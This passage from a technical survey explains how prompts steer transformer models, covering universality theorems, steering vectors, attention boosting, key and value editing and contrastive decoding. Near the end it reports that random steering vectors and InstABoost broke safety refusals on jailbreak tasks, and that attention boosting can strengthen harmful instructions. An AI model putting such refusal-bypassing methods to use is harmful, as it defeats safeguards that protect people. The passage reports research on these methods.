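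Wang and colleagues prove this for functions from sequences to sequences whose output never changes too steeply. They round all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves finitely many functions, and give each function its own prompt as an index. Suppose each token is a single number rounded to one of ten values, and inputs and outputs are two tokens long. There are then 100 possible inputs with 100 possible outputs each, which makes $10^{200}$ functions. If prompt tokens take the same ten values, the prompt needs 200 tokens to be different for every function. For four-token sequences, it needs 40,000. The prompt is as long as the function's complete table of answers, and the transformer is built to look them up. A finer grid also requires a deeper transformer, so no single transformer reaches every precision.

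The same researchers' negative result for a single layer, mentioned in the previous section, follows from the weighted average. Suppose two texts end in the same token, $x_0$, preceded by $x_1$ in one and $x_2$ in the other. If we ignore position, $x_0$ has the same query in both texts, so the prompt output $h_p$ is also the same. If the content output is zero in some entry in both texts, the head's output in that entry is $\lambda$ times the entry of $h_p$, where $\lambda$ is positive. A task that requires $+1$ there after $x_1$ and $-1$ after $x_2$ would therefore need that entry of $h_p$ to be both positive and negative, which is impossible for a prompt of any length.

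Wang and colleagues built two-example datasets of this kind, using tokens with ten entries. Lengthening the soft prompt reduced the error only up to a point, while a rank-two LoRA correction to the feed-forward block brought it below $10^{-10}$.

A second layer removes this obstacle. By then the hidden state of $x_0$ contains information about the token before it, so its query can differ between the two texts, and so can $h_p$. Wang and colleagues did not extend the two-example proof to several layers. Their weaker result for deep models applies if no block can stretch the difference between two inputs. Such a model never gives two different inputs exactly the same output, so no prompt can make it memorise a dataset in which two inputs share an output. Their bound on how far an attention block can stretch a difference rises with the size of the prompt's vectors. When they trained a soft prompt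 for LLaMA-7B, its vectors grew until the training error levelled off.

#### A single head as an interpolator

Petrov and his co-authors wrote the main source for the selection view in 2023, and later proved one of the strongest results on the other side. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) show that one attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function of a single token, provided the token's vector has length 1.

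Each prefix vector holds a control point $p_k$ and the value $f(p_k)$ that the target function takes there. The head's weights make the control point act as the key and the function's value as the value:

$$h_p(x) = \frac{\sum_k \exp(\kappa\, x\cdot p_k)\, f(p_k)}{\sum_k \exp(\kappa\, x\cdot p_k)}$$

The output is an average of the known values in which control points near $x$ count most, and $\kappa$ sets how quickly a control point's influence fades with distance from $x$. If two control points have values 0 and 10, and their dot products with $x$ are 0.9 and 0.5, the output is 4.0 for $\kappa = 1$ but 0.18 for $\kappa = 10$. With enough control points and a large enough $\kappa$, the average can approximate any continuous function. The model's weights also make the token's score with itself extremely low, so $\lambda$ is almost 1 and the content output contributes almost nothing.

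For tokens with $m + 1$ entries, where $m$ is at least 8, the prefix length guaranteed to be enough grows as the error to the power $-(10 + 14m + 4m^2)$. At $m = 8$ that exponent is $-378$, so halving the error multiplies the length by about $10^{114}$. Petrov and colleagues note that the prefix actually needed may be much shorter. By their comparison, the number of parameters needed when training the weights grows only as the error to the power $-m$, which at $m = 8$ is a factor of 256 for each halving.

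For functions of a whole sequence of $T$ tokens, the construction uses $T + 2$ attention layers. Two layers pack the sequence into a single number, and each remaining layer computes the output at one position from that number. A single head cannot do this because its control points respond to one token at a time.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers*, need only one attention layer with one head for sequences. Attention only gives each combination of prompt and input a distinct vector, and the feed-forward layers map every such vector to the right answer. The total size of the feed-forward layers grows exponentially with the combined length of prompt and input. This theorem doesn't contradict the two-example result, because that result assumes a feed-forward block that sends only a few vectors to any one output, and a block that works like a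 huge table breaks that assumption.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025), an eight-layer transformer with at most eight heads per layer achieves universality with much shorter prompts than the paper's general construction requires. To make this possible, its first feed-forward block uses a nonlinear function that standard models don't have.

#### Prompts as programs

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, prove that prompting is Turing-complete. Given the right prompt, one transformer of fixed size can compute any function that a computer can. The prompt is made of ordinary tokens and works like a program that the transformer runs. A fixed number of layers can do only a fixed amount of work per token, so the model has to carry out a long calculation by writing tokens and reading them back. Each function has one finite prompt that works for every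 input, but no length limit can hold for all these prompts, because there are infinitely many computable functions and only finitely many prompts below any given length.

Yu and colleagues show that text prompts of moderate length can't make any transformer produce every possible set of answers to certain questions. They see no conflict with the Turing-completeness result, because the transformer in that result is a special construction that resembles an earlier design with hard attention, which puts all of a head's weight on the highest-scoring tokens. An instruction in such a model keeps its full weight however long the text becomes, whereas their proof relies on softmax attention spreading out as texts grow.

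They also prove that if the designer of a transformer knows the questions in advance, and no question is the beginning of another, text prompts can make the transformer give any answers up to a chosen length.

| Theorem | Weights | Prompt | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Built for the chosen precision | Free vectors | Exponential in the size of the input |
| Petrov and colleagues (2024) | Built; one head, or $T+2$ layers for sequences | Free vectors in every layer | At most a very high power of 1/error |
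| Hu and colleagues | Built; one head and a vast feed-forward part | Free vectors at the input | Exponential in the size of the input and in 1/error |
| Qiu and colleagues | Built once for all functions | Text | Finite for each function, with no common limit |
| Yu and colleagues, positive result | Built for a known set of questions | Text | Roughly enough to hold all the answers |

### Do the theorems apply to trained models?

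Each result in the table is for a transformer whose weights the mathematician chose, so it doesn't establish whether a prompt can steer GPT-2 or LLaMA anywhere. Petrov and colleagues make this objection to their own theorem, calling the model it assumes "unlikely to occur in practice". They worry that universality might make undesirable behaviour impossible to rule out, but say it is unclear whether the risk carries over to real models. They guess that prompts do less in real models, changing how the model processes individual tokens while information moves between tokens along patterns learned in training.

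Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, have since removed much of the dependence on special weights. They draw the weights of a one-layer, one-head attention model at random and leave them untrained. With probability 1, soft prompts can make this model approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions.

Their method also interpolates between known values, but here the prompt has to adapt to the weights. Given samples $y_k$ of the function at points $x_k$, each prompt vector must produce a key and a value that satisfy

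$$\frac{q(x)\cdot k_k}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \frac{x\cdot x_k}{r^2} - \frac{\lVert x_k\rVert^2}{2r^2} + \beta, \qquad v_k = y_k$$

for every input $x$, where $r$ sets how far each sample's influence reaches. (Only one entry of the value matters, because the model reads out a single number.) After the softmax, these scores weight each sample by a bell curve centred on $x_k$. If $x$ has $d$ entries, the conditions amount to $d + 2$ linear equations for each prompt vector. They always have a solution if the equations are independent, and for random weights in a wide enough model they almost surely are. The constant $\beta$ multiplies $Z_P$ by $e^{\beta}$, which drives $\lambda$ towards 1 and suppresses the token's attention to itself.

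The prompts are shorter than in the earlier theorems but still grow quickly as the allowed error shrinks. For functions of bounded steepness, ignoring logarithmic factors, the squared error falls as $n^{-2/(2+d)}$ with $n$ prompt vectors, where $d$ now counts only the directions in which the inputs vary. Cutting the squared error to a tenth takes about 32 times as many vectors if $d = 1$, and a million times as many if $d = 10$.

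This is strong evidence against the claim that prompts can only select abilities, if "prompts" includes soft prompts, because a random network has no abilities to select. But the prompt already contains nearly everything the network computes, as a list of samples that the network averages. Because $\lambda$ is close to 1, the text affects the result only through one token's query. The construction does not make content tokens interact in a new way. The double histogram seems to need such an interaction, and depth would have to provide it.

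Standard models also differ from this one in ways that matter to the proof. Most rescale each hidden state before attention, so a prompt vector can't raise $\beta$ just by having a large norm. Hsu and Lai mention repeating the prompt as another way to increase its weight, but that would make the prompt even longer. A head in GPT-2 also reduces a hidden state of 768 or more entries to a query of 64, so a function computed this way in one head can depend on at most 64 directions of its input.

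Training may even make a model harder to steer. With soft prompts, Genewein and colleagues could steer an untrained transformer, but not a trained one, to the two-coin source. They explain that training fixes the rule by which a model updates its internal state with each new token. A prompt can set the starting state, but later updates follow that rule and can move the state away from where the task needs it. A random network's updates may happen not to disrupt the task over 50 tosses, whereas a trained network's updates have been shaped to do something else. Theorems about almost all random weights don't cover this case, because trained weights are not drawn at random.

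To show that universality holds for a trained model, someone would have to state a condition on the weights, check that the model meets it with its rescaling, residual stream and many heads in place, and show that the required prompt is short enough to use. One can check Hsu and Lai's independence condition in a given head, but it covers only one layer and a single input token. Petrov and colleagues say that the reverse task, finding out which functions a given trained model can be prompted to compute, is considerably harder. They point out that a designer could instead make a model steerable by giving every layer one head with the interpolating weights from their proof. That would guarantee control over how the model processes single tokens, but not over how it combines them.

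The argument for text prompts needs one more step, because they must produce the required vectors using words from a fixed vocabulary. Petrov and colleagues argue that a string of ordinary tokens can encode each soft-prompt vector to any precision, but this again requires the model to have weights that decode the string. Even when a suitable prompt exists, it may be too hard to find in practice. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a text prompt of moderate length can bring a transformer's error on a task below a given level is NP-complete, even for a task with one question and one answer. Unless P equals NP, no efficient method can answer this question for every model and task, though a search may still succeed in particular cases.

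## The view that a prompt is a shift of adjustable strength

A user can influence a prompt's mixing weight only indirectly, for example by rewording or repeating the instruction. But if an instruction works by adding a shift, one could estimate the shift, leave out the instruction, and add the shift back at any strength, such as half or twice the size the written instruction produces.

### Fractional Reasoning

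Liu and colleagues used this argument to develop Fractional Reasoning, a method that varies how strongly a model reasons step by step. It adapts in-context vectors, a 2024 technique that extracts a direction from worked examples and adds it to the model's hidden states instead of putting the examples in the prompt.

Fractional Reasoning starts from two opposite instructions, "Solve the mathematics problem with step-by-step detailed reasoning" and "Solve the mathematics problem with direct answering". The researchers put each of them in front of the same $m$ questions and record the last token's hidden state in every layer. Write $d_i$ for the difference between the two recordings for question $i$. They then look for the direction $u$, of length 1, along which these differences are largest:

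$$u = \arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert = 1}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} (u\cdot d_i)^2$$

This is the first principal direction of the differences. If the differences for two questions were $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, $u$ would be $(1, 0)$, which keeps only what the differences share. Because the formula squares the products, $(-1, 0)$ would score equally well, so one must also choose the sign that makes $u$ point towards step-by-step reasoning.

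The model then reads a new question without either instruction. The method adds $\alpha u$ to every token's hidden state $h_t$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen strength, and restores the original length:

$$\tilde h_t = (h_t + \alpha u)\,\frac{\lVert h_t\rVert}{\lVert h_t + \alpha u\rVert}$$

For example, adding $(2, 0)$ to the hidden state $(3, 4)$ gives $(5, 4)$, and rescaling that to the original length of 5 gives about $(3.90, 3.12)$. The rescaling keeps the hidden state at a size that later layers can handle, but it also shrinks the second component from 4 to 3.12, even though the addition didn't change it.

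Larger values of $\alpha$ make the answers longer. One GSM8K problem asks how long Carla needs to download a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute if a 20-minute restart interrupts her at 40% and she has to begin again. With $\alpha = -0.12$, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed no working and gave the wrong answer, 120 minutes. Without steering, it showed some working but still answered 120. With $\alpha = 0.12$, it wrote out each step and reached the correct answer, 160.

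No single strength suits every question, so Liu and colleagues drew values of $\alpha$ at random between −0.15 and 0.15 and generated several answers at each. They then selected one answer either by majority voting, which picks the most frequent answer, or by best-of-N, which picks the answer that a separate scoring model rates highest. The baseline applied the same selection rules to the same number of answers, all generated from the standard prompt. The table gives average accuracy over GSM8K, the competition problems of MATH500, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

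| Model and selection rule | Standard prompt | Varied strength |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, majority vote | 52.6% | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, best-of-N | 50.1% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, majority vote | 67.8% | 71.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, best-of-N | 67.6% | 72.5% |

(The three scores behind the 56.0% actually average 56.7%.) The method also helped DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model already trained to reason at length. Its majority-vote accuracy rose from 87.1% to 92.7% on GSM8K and from 48.5% to 52.5% on GPQA.

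For reflection prompts, which tell a model to check and correct an earlier answer, Liu and colleagues replaced the single direction with an interpolation. They ran the model on the question and the earlier answer with and without the prompt, then mixed each token's two hidden states:

$$\tilde h_t = (1-\beta)\,h_t + \beta\,h_t^{\text{prompt}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

This is closer to the identity. If we mix the two outputs of a first-layer head in the same way, the result is

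$$(1-\beta)\,h_c + \beta\big[(1-\lambda)\,h_c + \lambda h_p\big] = (1-\beta\lambda)\,h_c + \beta\lambda\,h_p$$

so $\beta$ scales the mixing weight exactly. In deeper layers the prompted states also carry changes from earlier layers, and the mixture no longer corresponds to a run with a smaller $\lambda$.

In one example, the model's earlier answer was 94 and the correct answer was 163. The model repeated 94 at $\alpha = 0$, found 163 at $\alpha = 0.5$, and overshot to 243 at $\alpha = 1$. Majority voting over three strengths gave an average accuracy of 60.6% for Qwen and 48.1% for Llama, compared with 58.0% and 45.9% for three answers from the ordinary reflection prompt. The experiments kept $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so $\beta$ never exceeded one half and the strongest setting was only halfway to the prompted state.

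### Variety as a rival explanation

The strengths in the main experiment average to zero, so the method does not push the model towards more reasoning overall. Half of the samples lean towards direct answers. The gain must come from varying the strength and then selecting one answer, and other sources of variety might produce a similar gain.

Suppose a model solves half of a set of problems only when it answers briefly, and the other half only when it writes out its working. Twenty long answers per problem will include a correct one for only half of the problems, while ten long and ten short answers will include one for all of them. Liu and colleagues credit the gain to better coverage of possible solutions. A stronger baseline would spread the same number of answers over differently worded instructions, from "answer briefly" to "explain every step". Without that comparison, we cannot tell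 how much of the gain requires a continuous control inside the model.

The gain is also no test of the identity, which holds for any prompt in a softmax layer whether or not steering improves accuracy. Nor does $u$ estimate the shift from the identity. It comes from whole hidden states, and it compares two instructions with each other instead of comparing an instruction with none. In a first-layer head, if the two instructions have equal length and equal mixing weights, the difference between the two outputs is

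$$\lambda\,(h_p^{+} - h_c) - \lambda\,(h_p^{-} - h_c) = \lambda\,(h_p^{+} - h_p^{-})$$

where the plus and minus signs mark the two instructions. The content output cancels, so the contrast gives no estimate of how much a prompt scales it down.

### Why a fixed vector cannot match the shift

A steering vector adds the same displacement to every token, but the shift $\lambda(h_p - h_c)$ depends on each token's query and content output. If two tokens both have a mixing weight of 0.5 and a prompt output of $(0, 2)$, but their content outputs are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, -2)$, the prompt shifts them by $(-1, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$. Adding the average shift, $(-0.5, 1.5)$, would be wrong for both tokens. Halving each content output and then adding $(0, 1)$ gives the correct results, because the prompt scales down the content output as well as adding to it.

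Each head also has its own mixing weight, so a vector added to the residual stream cannot strengthen the prompt's effect in one head without changing the others. Attention can only place a head's output between $h_c$ and $h_p$, but a steering vector can push far beyond $h_p$ or, with a negative $\alpha$, away from the prompt.

Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, fit a rule that can scale as well as add. They call their method Attention-Patching and use it to replace worked examples in a prompt. They run a model on questions and answers with and without the examples in front, then measure how each layer's attention output changes. With $Z$ for the head outputs in the run without examples, a regression fits a matrix $\Delta W$ and a vector $\Delta b$ in each layer so that

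$$\text{change in attention output} \approx Z\,\Delta W + \Delta b$$

$\Delta b$ is an ordinary steering vector, and $\Delta W$ lets the correction depend on the token. If all tokens had the same $\lambda$ and $h_p$ in each first-layer head, the first-layer shift would have exactly this form. $\Delta W$ would scale down each head's contribution, and $\Delta b$ would add the prompt outputs. Because the output projection $W_O$ is also linear, the method adds both terms, scaled by a single number, to the model's existing parameters. Running the patched model then takes about as much compute as running the original without examples.

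The researchers tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 12 classification benchmarks, each with its own patch.

| What the model received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 78.6% |
| In-context vectors | 74.5% |
| Patch with $\Delta b$ only | 72.8% |
| Patch with $\Delta W$ only | 80.6% |
| Full patch | 80.7% |

Adding the fixed vector did slightly worse than adding nothing, and the part that varies with the token supplied almost the whole gain. The gap was also large on GSM8K, where the model had to write out solutions. Accuracy was 69.6% with about 1,000 tokens of examples, 70.4% with the full patch, and 52.1% with in-context vectors, compared with 51.4% on the question alone.

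These tests used examples, which carry information about the task that a short instruction may not, so a fixed vector might be better at replacing an instruction such as "Think step by step". High accuracy also doesn't show that the patch reproduces the prompt's effect. The full patch was more accurate than prompting with the examples whose effect it was meant to copy, and the researchers fitted it on up to 25 labelled cases per class beyond those in the prompt.

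### Reproducing a prompt token by steering another token

Steering can match a prompt exactly under narrow conditions. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, consider a single head and hold all the hidden states entering its layer fixed. They ask whether changing an existing token $t$ can have the same effect on a later token's output as adding a prompt token $p$. They place $p$ after the text, but the order doesn't affect the algebra for one fixed query.

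Write $a_t$ and $a_p$ for the exponentials of the two tokens' scores. To stand in for both tokens, the changed token needs an exponential and a value of

$$a' = a_t + a_p, \qquad v' = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}$$

The numerator and denominator of the head's output are then the same as if $p$ were present. For instance, if $a_t = 1$ and $a_p = 3$, the changed token must have a score of $\ln 4$ and a value of $\frac{1}{4}v_t + \frac{3}{4}v_p$.

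Moving $t$'s hidden state part of the way towards $p$'s produces the required value. The score then needs a separate correction, which is possible if some direction in the hidden state changes the score for this query without changing the value. This condition is easy to satisfy for one head, because its values have far fewer entries than the hidden state, but it may be impossible to satisfy for all heads at once. If the heads' value maps together preserve every direction in the hidden state, any change that corrects a score also changes at least one head's value.

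The displacement depends on the prompt, the text and the query. A displacement chosen for one query still matches the prompt's effect on another if the difference between the queries is perpendicular to two directions. One is set by the difference between the keys of $p$ and $t$, and the other by the effect of the displacement on $t$'s key. For other queries, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from the set that meets both conditions. A longer prompt or more steered tokens can add conditions, so that the match holds for fewer queries.

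Zhu and Zhu checked this in OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. With more prompt tokens or more steered tokens, fewer directions of change preserved the match and the errors tended to grow. This is evidence against replacing a long instruction with one vector at every position, though the vector could still have a similar effect on behaviour.

In their behavioural experiments, they steered only the last input token, or that token and the next four, and then let the model continue without steering. They estimated the directions in the ordinary way, as the difference between average hidden states on positive and negative examples. These directions correlated strongly with those from the matching construction. Across five tasks and four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, steering so few tokens often kept much of the control that steering every token gave, and it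 reduced accuracy on unrelated questions less. In one case, steering the last token of a request for drug synthesis instructions made the model begin with "Sorry" and continue refusing.

This persistence complicates the view that a prompt is a shift of adjustable strength. After the intervention ends, both the altered hidden states and the word "Sorry" itself can still affect later tokens, and Zhu and Zhu's experiments don't separate the two effects. Ordinary prompting did better than steering on sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer in a box. Steering did better on safety and on giving the answer in plain text, which went against the models' usual format.

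### Raising the mixing weight directly

Instead of imitating the shift, one can keep the instruction and change how much attention it receives. If we add a constant $b$ to the score of every prompt token, $Z_P$ grows by a factor of $e^b$ and $Z_C$ stays the same. The odds of attending to the prompt therefore grow by that factor:

$$\frac{\lambda'}{1-\lambda'} = e^{b}\,\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

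With $b = \ln 4$, a weight of 5% becomes about 17%. For given hidden states, $h_p$ and $h_c$ don't change, so changing $b$ moves the head's output along the line between them. At least within one layer, this is exactly the adjustable shift that the identity describes.

In the logistic form, $b$ adds to $\delta$. A boost of $\ln 4$ offsets a fourfold increase in content, but $\lambda$ still falls as the text grows. Serving software that already stores $\log Z_P$ and $\log Z_C$ separately could apply the boost by adding $b$ to $\log Z_P$ before merging the two outputs.

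PASTA (2024), an early method of this kind, acts in selected heads, where it multiplies attention to everything outside the instruction by a small factor, typically 0.01. This is equivalent to adding $b = \ln 100$ to the instruction's scores. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) compares PASTA with two methods that act in every head. SpotLight adds $\ln(\lambda^*/\lambda)$ to the instruction's scores wherever the instruction's current weight $\lambda$ is below a target minimum $\lambda^*$. The paper's own method, InstABoost, adds the same $b$ to the instruction's scores for every token in every head and layer.

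| Method and setting | A weight of 5% becomes | A weight of 0.5% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| PASTA, factor 0.01 | 84% | 33% |
| SpotLight, target 20% | 17.4% | 16.7% |
| InstABoost, $e^b = 4$ | 17.4% | 2.0% |
| InstABoost, $e^b = 19$ | 50% | 8.7% |

SpotLight multiplies the odds by $\lambda^*/\lambda$, which is slightly less than the factor needed to reach its target, so it falls a little short. It nearly removes the effect of length, but it also forces attention to the instruction in heads that had almost ignored it. InstABoost preserves the differences between heads. With $e^b = 19$, a head that gave the instruction 0.1% of its attention still gives it only 1.9%.

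Guardieiro and colleagues tested these methods on 15 tasks with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each task had an instruction, such as to sound sad, and a measure of how often the model did what the instruction required. They also tried steering vectors without the instruction, including a random vector.

| Method (success, %) | Persona | Emotion | Jailbreak | Questions | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
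| Instruction alone | 86.0 | 69.3 | 0.0 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| PASTA | 88.5 | 82.3 | 0.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| SpotLight | 79.0 | 92.7 | 2.5 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| InstABoost | 92.5 | 88.0 | 59.4 | 62.5 | 62.0 |
| Linear steering vector | 58.0 | 27.0 | 66.2 | 59.0 | 48.0 |
| Random steering vector | 25.5 | 3.3 | 82.5 | 53.5 | 31.0 |

Extra attention to the instruction clearly helped the model adopt a persona or an emotion, but it didn't help with factual questions, where too little attention may not have been the problem. PASTA was at some disadvantage because the researchers tuned the strength of the other two methods on separate examples but kept PASTA's fixed.

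The random vector did best on the jailbreak tasks, where success means getting the model to answer harmful requests. A vector can therefore break a refusal without pointing in a meaningful direction, so success on these tasks is weak evidence that a vector captures what an instruction does. InstABoost reached 59.4%, so strengthening an instruction does not always make a model safer. Anyone who can change a model's attention scores can strengthen a harmful instruction as easily as a protective one.

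Strong settings caused different problems for each method. When the model had to sound sad while answering "How do you define art?", a moderate steering vector gave a relevant answer, but raising its strength from 0.4 to 0.6 produced a loop of phrases about loss. With SpotLight, the model answered the question at a target of 20%, but at 40% it described its own sadness and ignored art. InstABoost still gave a relevant answer at $e^b = 19$, with some loss of fluency.

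The identity helps explain these failures. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the content output disappears from the head's result, along with anything the head could contribute about the question. A steering vector doesn't change the question's attention weights in the layer where it acts, but it can push the hidden states to values that no ordinary text would produce.

### Editing keys and values

PASTA needs the full table of attention weights, which fast attention programs avoid storing. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, edit the keys beforehand instead. In simplified form, their method SEKA replaces the key $k_j$ of each highlighted token with

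$$k_j' = k_j + g\,P\,k_j$$

where $P$ is a projection that keeps only certain directions and $g$ is the strength. The score then rises or falls by $b_{ij} = g\,q_i\cdot P k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$. This is no longer a constant. If $w_{ij}$ is the share of the highlighted group's attention that token $j$ received before the edit, the odds of attending to the group grow by a factor of

$$\sum_{j \in P} w_{ij}\, e^{b_{ij}}$$

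Here the sum is over the highlighted tokens instead of the prompt tokens. The highlighted tokens receive different boosts, so attention within the group also changes, and the edit affects both $h_p$ and $\lambda$.

Li and colleagues choose the directions by comparing a passage's keys when it appears alone, with a relevant question, and with an irrelevant question. They apply the edit only in heads whose keys changed enough between the two questions. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. CounterFact tests whether a model accepts a highlighted fact that contradicts its training, and Bias in Bios asks for a person's occupation. The pronoun task requires the model to replace every "he" and "she" with "they".

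| Method (score, %) | CounterFact | Bias in Bios | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlighting | 45.0 | 79.8 | 90.5 |
| Asterisks around the text | 57.7 | 82.9 | 93.9 |
| PASTA | 97.2 | 89.6 | 94.6 |
| SEKA | 99.0 | 91.0 | 93.3 |
| SEKA, random directions | 95.0 | 86.6 | 88.7 |
| SEKA, random directions in all heads | 86.1 | 71.8 | 37.0 |

Random directions can score high on CounterFact because a random projection keeps, on average, the same fraction of every direction. Adding $gPk_j$ therefore mostly scales up the existing key and its attention scores. A highlighted token that already matched the query gains attention, even though the directions were not learned. But applying the edit in every head ruined performance on the pronoun task, so strength alone is not a safe control.

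In a test with Qwen3-8B, SEKA added 0.03 seconds to an average of 0.55 seconds per input, while PASTA added 1.03 seconds. SEKA also helped models find an answer in the middle of 30 passages, where they often miss it. Highlighting all the passages did not help there and sometimes lowered accuracy. This is consistent with attention having a fixed total, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged.

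Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-Δ*, edit values as well as keys. If the same value edit applies to every token in the highlighted group, the group's output becomes

$$h_p' = h_p + g_V\,w\,P_V\,h_p$$

for given attention weights, where $g_V$ is the strength, $w$ is a weight for the head and $P_V$ is a projection. Within the shift $\lambda(h_p - h_c)$, the key edit mainly changes $\lambda$ and the value edit changes $h_p$. With a value edit, the head's output can leave the original line between $h_c$ and $h_p$.

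On Bias in Bios with Qwen3-4B, editing only keys raised accuracy from 79.8% to 92.4%, while editing only values raised it to 82.4%. Editing both gave no further gain. Ge and colleagues recommend editing values when fluency matters. Editing only values kept fluency at its original level of about 4.6, compared with 3.7 for SEKA. But editing both gave a fluency score of 4.12, slightly below the 4.13 for keys alone, so this test doesn't show that adding value edits makes the text more fluent.

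Value editing improved Gemma3-4B's pronoun score by about one point. It lowered Gemma3-12B's CounterFact score from 98.9% to 93.4%, and the experiments don't show why. On the pronoun task, the best key strength for Gemma3-12B was negative. Users therefore can't assume that a higher setting will always make a model follow the prompt more closely, and they need to tune the strength for each model and task.

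### Trained prompts outside the softmax

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* ends the competition for attention between a trained prefix and the text. It first replaces the variable mixing weight with a constant, then replaces the prefix's keys and values with a trained matrix $M$. After some simplification, the head's output is

$$h_i = h_c + \phi(q_i)^{\top} M$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The content output keeps its full weight, and the added term depends on the query but not on the length of the text. The bound of $2\lambda V$ on an ordinary prompt's shift no longer applies, because training can make $M$ as large as it needs to be.

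In a test with one training example per class, this design scored 71.2% on a BigBench classification task with LLaMA2-7B-Chat, compared with 21.3% for an ordinary prefix and 67.4% for LoRA. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the scores were 76.6%, 52.0% and 61.4%, in the same order. These gains don't isolate the effect of leaving the softmax, because $M$ also allows more varied additions than a short list of value vectors. A fairer test of the competition would keep the prefix's keys and values and change only the mixing rule.

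Zero-initialised attention, which LLaMA-Adapter introduced in 2023, is closer to such a test. It gives the trained prompt its own softmax and multiplies the result by a learned gate $g$, so the output is $h_c + g\,h_p$. The gate starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as if the prompt were absent, and training gradually raises the prompt's influence. In both designs, longer text doesn't dilute the prompt's strength, but training sets that strength, so a user would still need a separate multiplier to adjust it for one question.

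### Scaling the difference between predictions

One can also scale a prompt's strength after the last layer. Contrastive decoding, like the classifier-free guidance that researchers tried against instruction drift, runs the model with and without the prompt. With $z_1$ for the scores that the prompted run gives each possible next token and $z_0$ for those from the unprompted run, it samples from

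$$z = z_0 + \alpha\,(z_1 - z_0)$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary prompting, and a larger $\alpha$ exaggerates the prompt's effect. A run with a default system prompt can also replace the unprompted run, so that the difference reflects only how the chosen prompt differs from the default.

Suppose a prompt asks for French, and the model must choose between one French and one English word. If the French word's probability is 20% without the prompt and 60% with it, the prompt multiplies its odds by 6. With $\alpha = 2$ the factor is 36, and the probability rises to 90%. This calculation includes everything the prompt did in every layer, so it doesn't depend on whether the shift inside the model is fixed or varies by token. It doesn't require access to hidden states, but it requires the scores with and without the prompt at every step.

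Selective Prompt Anchoring, a 2025 method, applies this kind of contrast to a highlighted part of the prompt. In Li and colleagues' comparison, it raised Gemma3-4B's CounterFact score from 55.0% to 93.9%. On Bias in Bios, it lowered accuracy in all five models they tried, for example, from 76.1% to 37.0% in Qwen3-8B. It also took 5.87 seconds per input, more than ten times as long as the unmodified model.

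High strengths are risky because the contrast depends on ratios. A nonsensical token might have odds of one in a million without the prompt and one in ten thousand with it, so it almost never appears in ordinary prompting. But the prompt has multiplied its odds by 100. If the alternatives' scores stay the same, $\alpha = 2$ raises its odds to one in a hundred, and $\alpha = 3$ makes it as likely as all the alternatives together. Many implementations therefore exclude tokens with very low probability in the prompted run.

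## Where the views disagree, and what measurements of real models show

The views make different predictions about the hidden states of a prompted model. If a prompt is essentially a shift, adding one vector should reproduce most of its effect on any text. If depth matters most, the change should grow from layer to layer and depend on the text. If a prompt only selects, the model should already contain whatever the prompt brings out.

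### Is the effect mostly one common shift?

In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte gave a model the same texts under two different instructions and looked for a rule that turns the hidden states of the first run into those of the second. They tested three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) on three collections of texts, and three models that also read images on three collections of pictures. One of the text collections has 1,920 short stories that combine eight emotions with eight topics, and its two instructions were "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" In every layer, they recorded the hidden state of the last input token, from which the model begins its answer.

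They fitted five kinds of rule, each of which includes the ones above it.

| Rule | What it adds | Can it change which texts lie relatively close together? |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The same vector for every text | No |
| Rotation | A rotation or reflection, and one overall scaling | No |
| Axis scaling | A separate scaling for each rotated axis | Yes |
| Affine | Any linear mixing of the entries, including shear | Yes |
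| Nonlinear | A small neural network | Yes |

Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted each rule on four fifths of the texts and measured how much of the squared change it explained in the remaining fifth. Translation explained the largest share. The affine rule added the next largest share, followed by rotation, and axis scaling and the nonlinear network added the least. Translation dominated in the early layers, and the more complex rules contributed mainly in the middle and late layers.

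The total change also grew with depth. The squared distance between the two runs' hidden states, relative to their squared size, rose from 0.0001–0.01 in early layers to 0.1–1 in the last ones. This would be expected if each layer adds to the changes from earlier layers.

The weighted average helps explain why simple rules do well. Suppose that in some first-layer head, each prompt has the same $\lambda$ and the same $h_p$ for every text. Switching from prompt A to prompt B then changes the head's output from $h^A$ to

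$$h^B = \frac{1-\lambda_B}{1-\lambda_A}\left(h^A - \lambda_A h_p^A\right) + \lambda_B h_p^B$$

If the two mixing weights are equal, the change is a pure translation by $\lambda(h_p^B - h_p^A)$. If they differ, each head's output is also rescaled by its own factor, so the change is affine for the attention block as a whole. How much $\lambda$ and $h_p$ vary across texts in a real model has to be measured.

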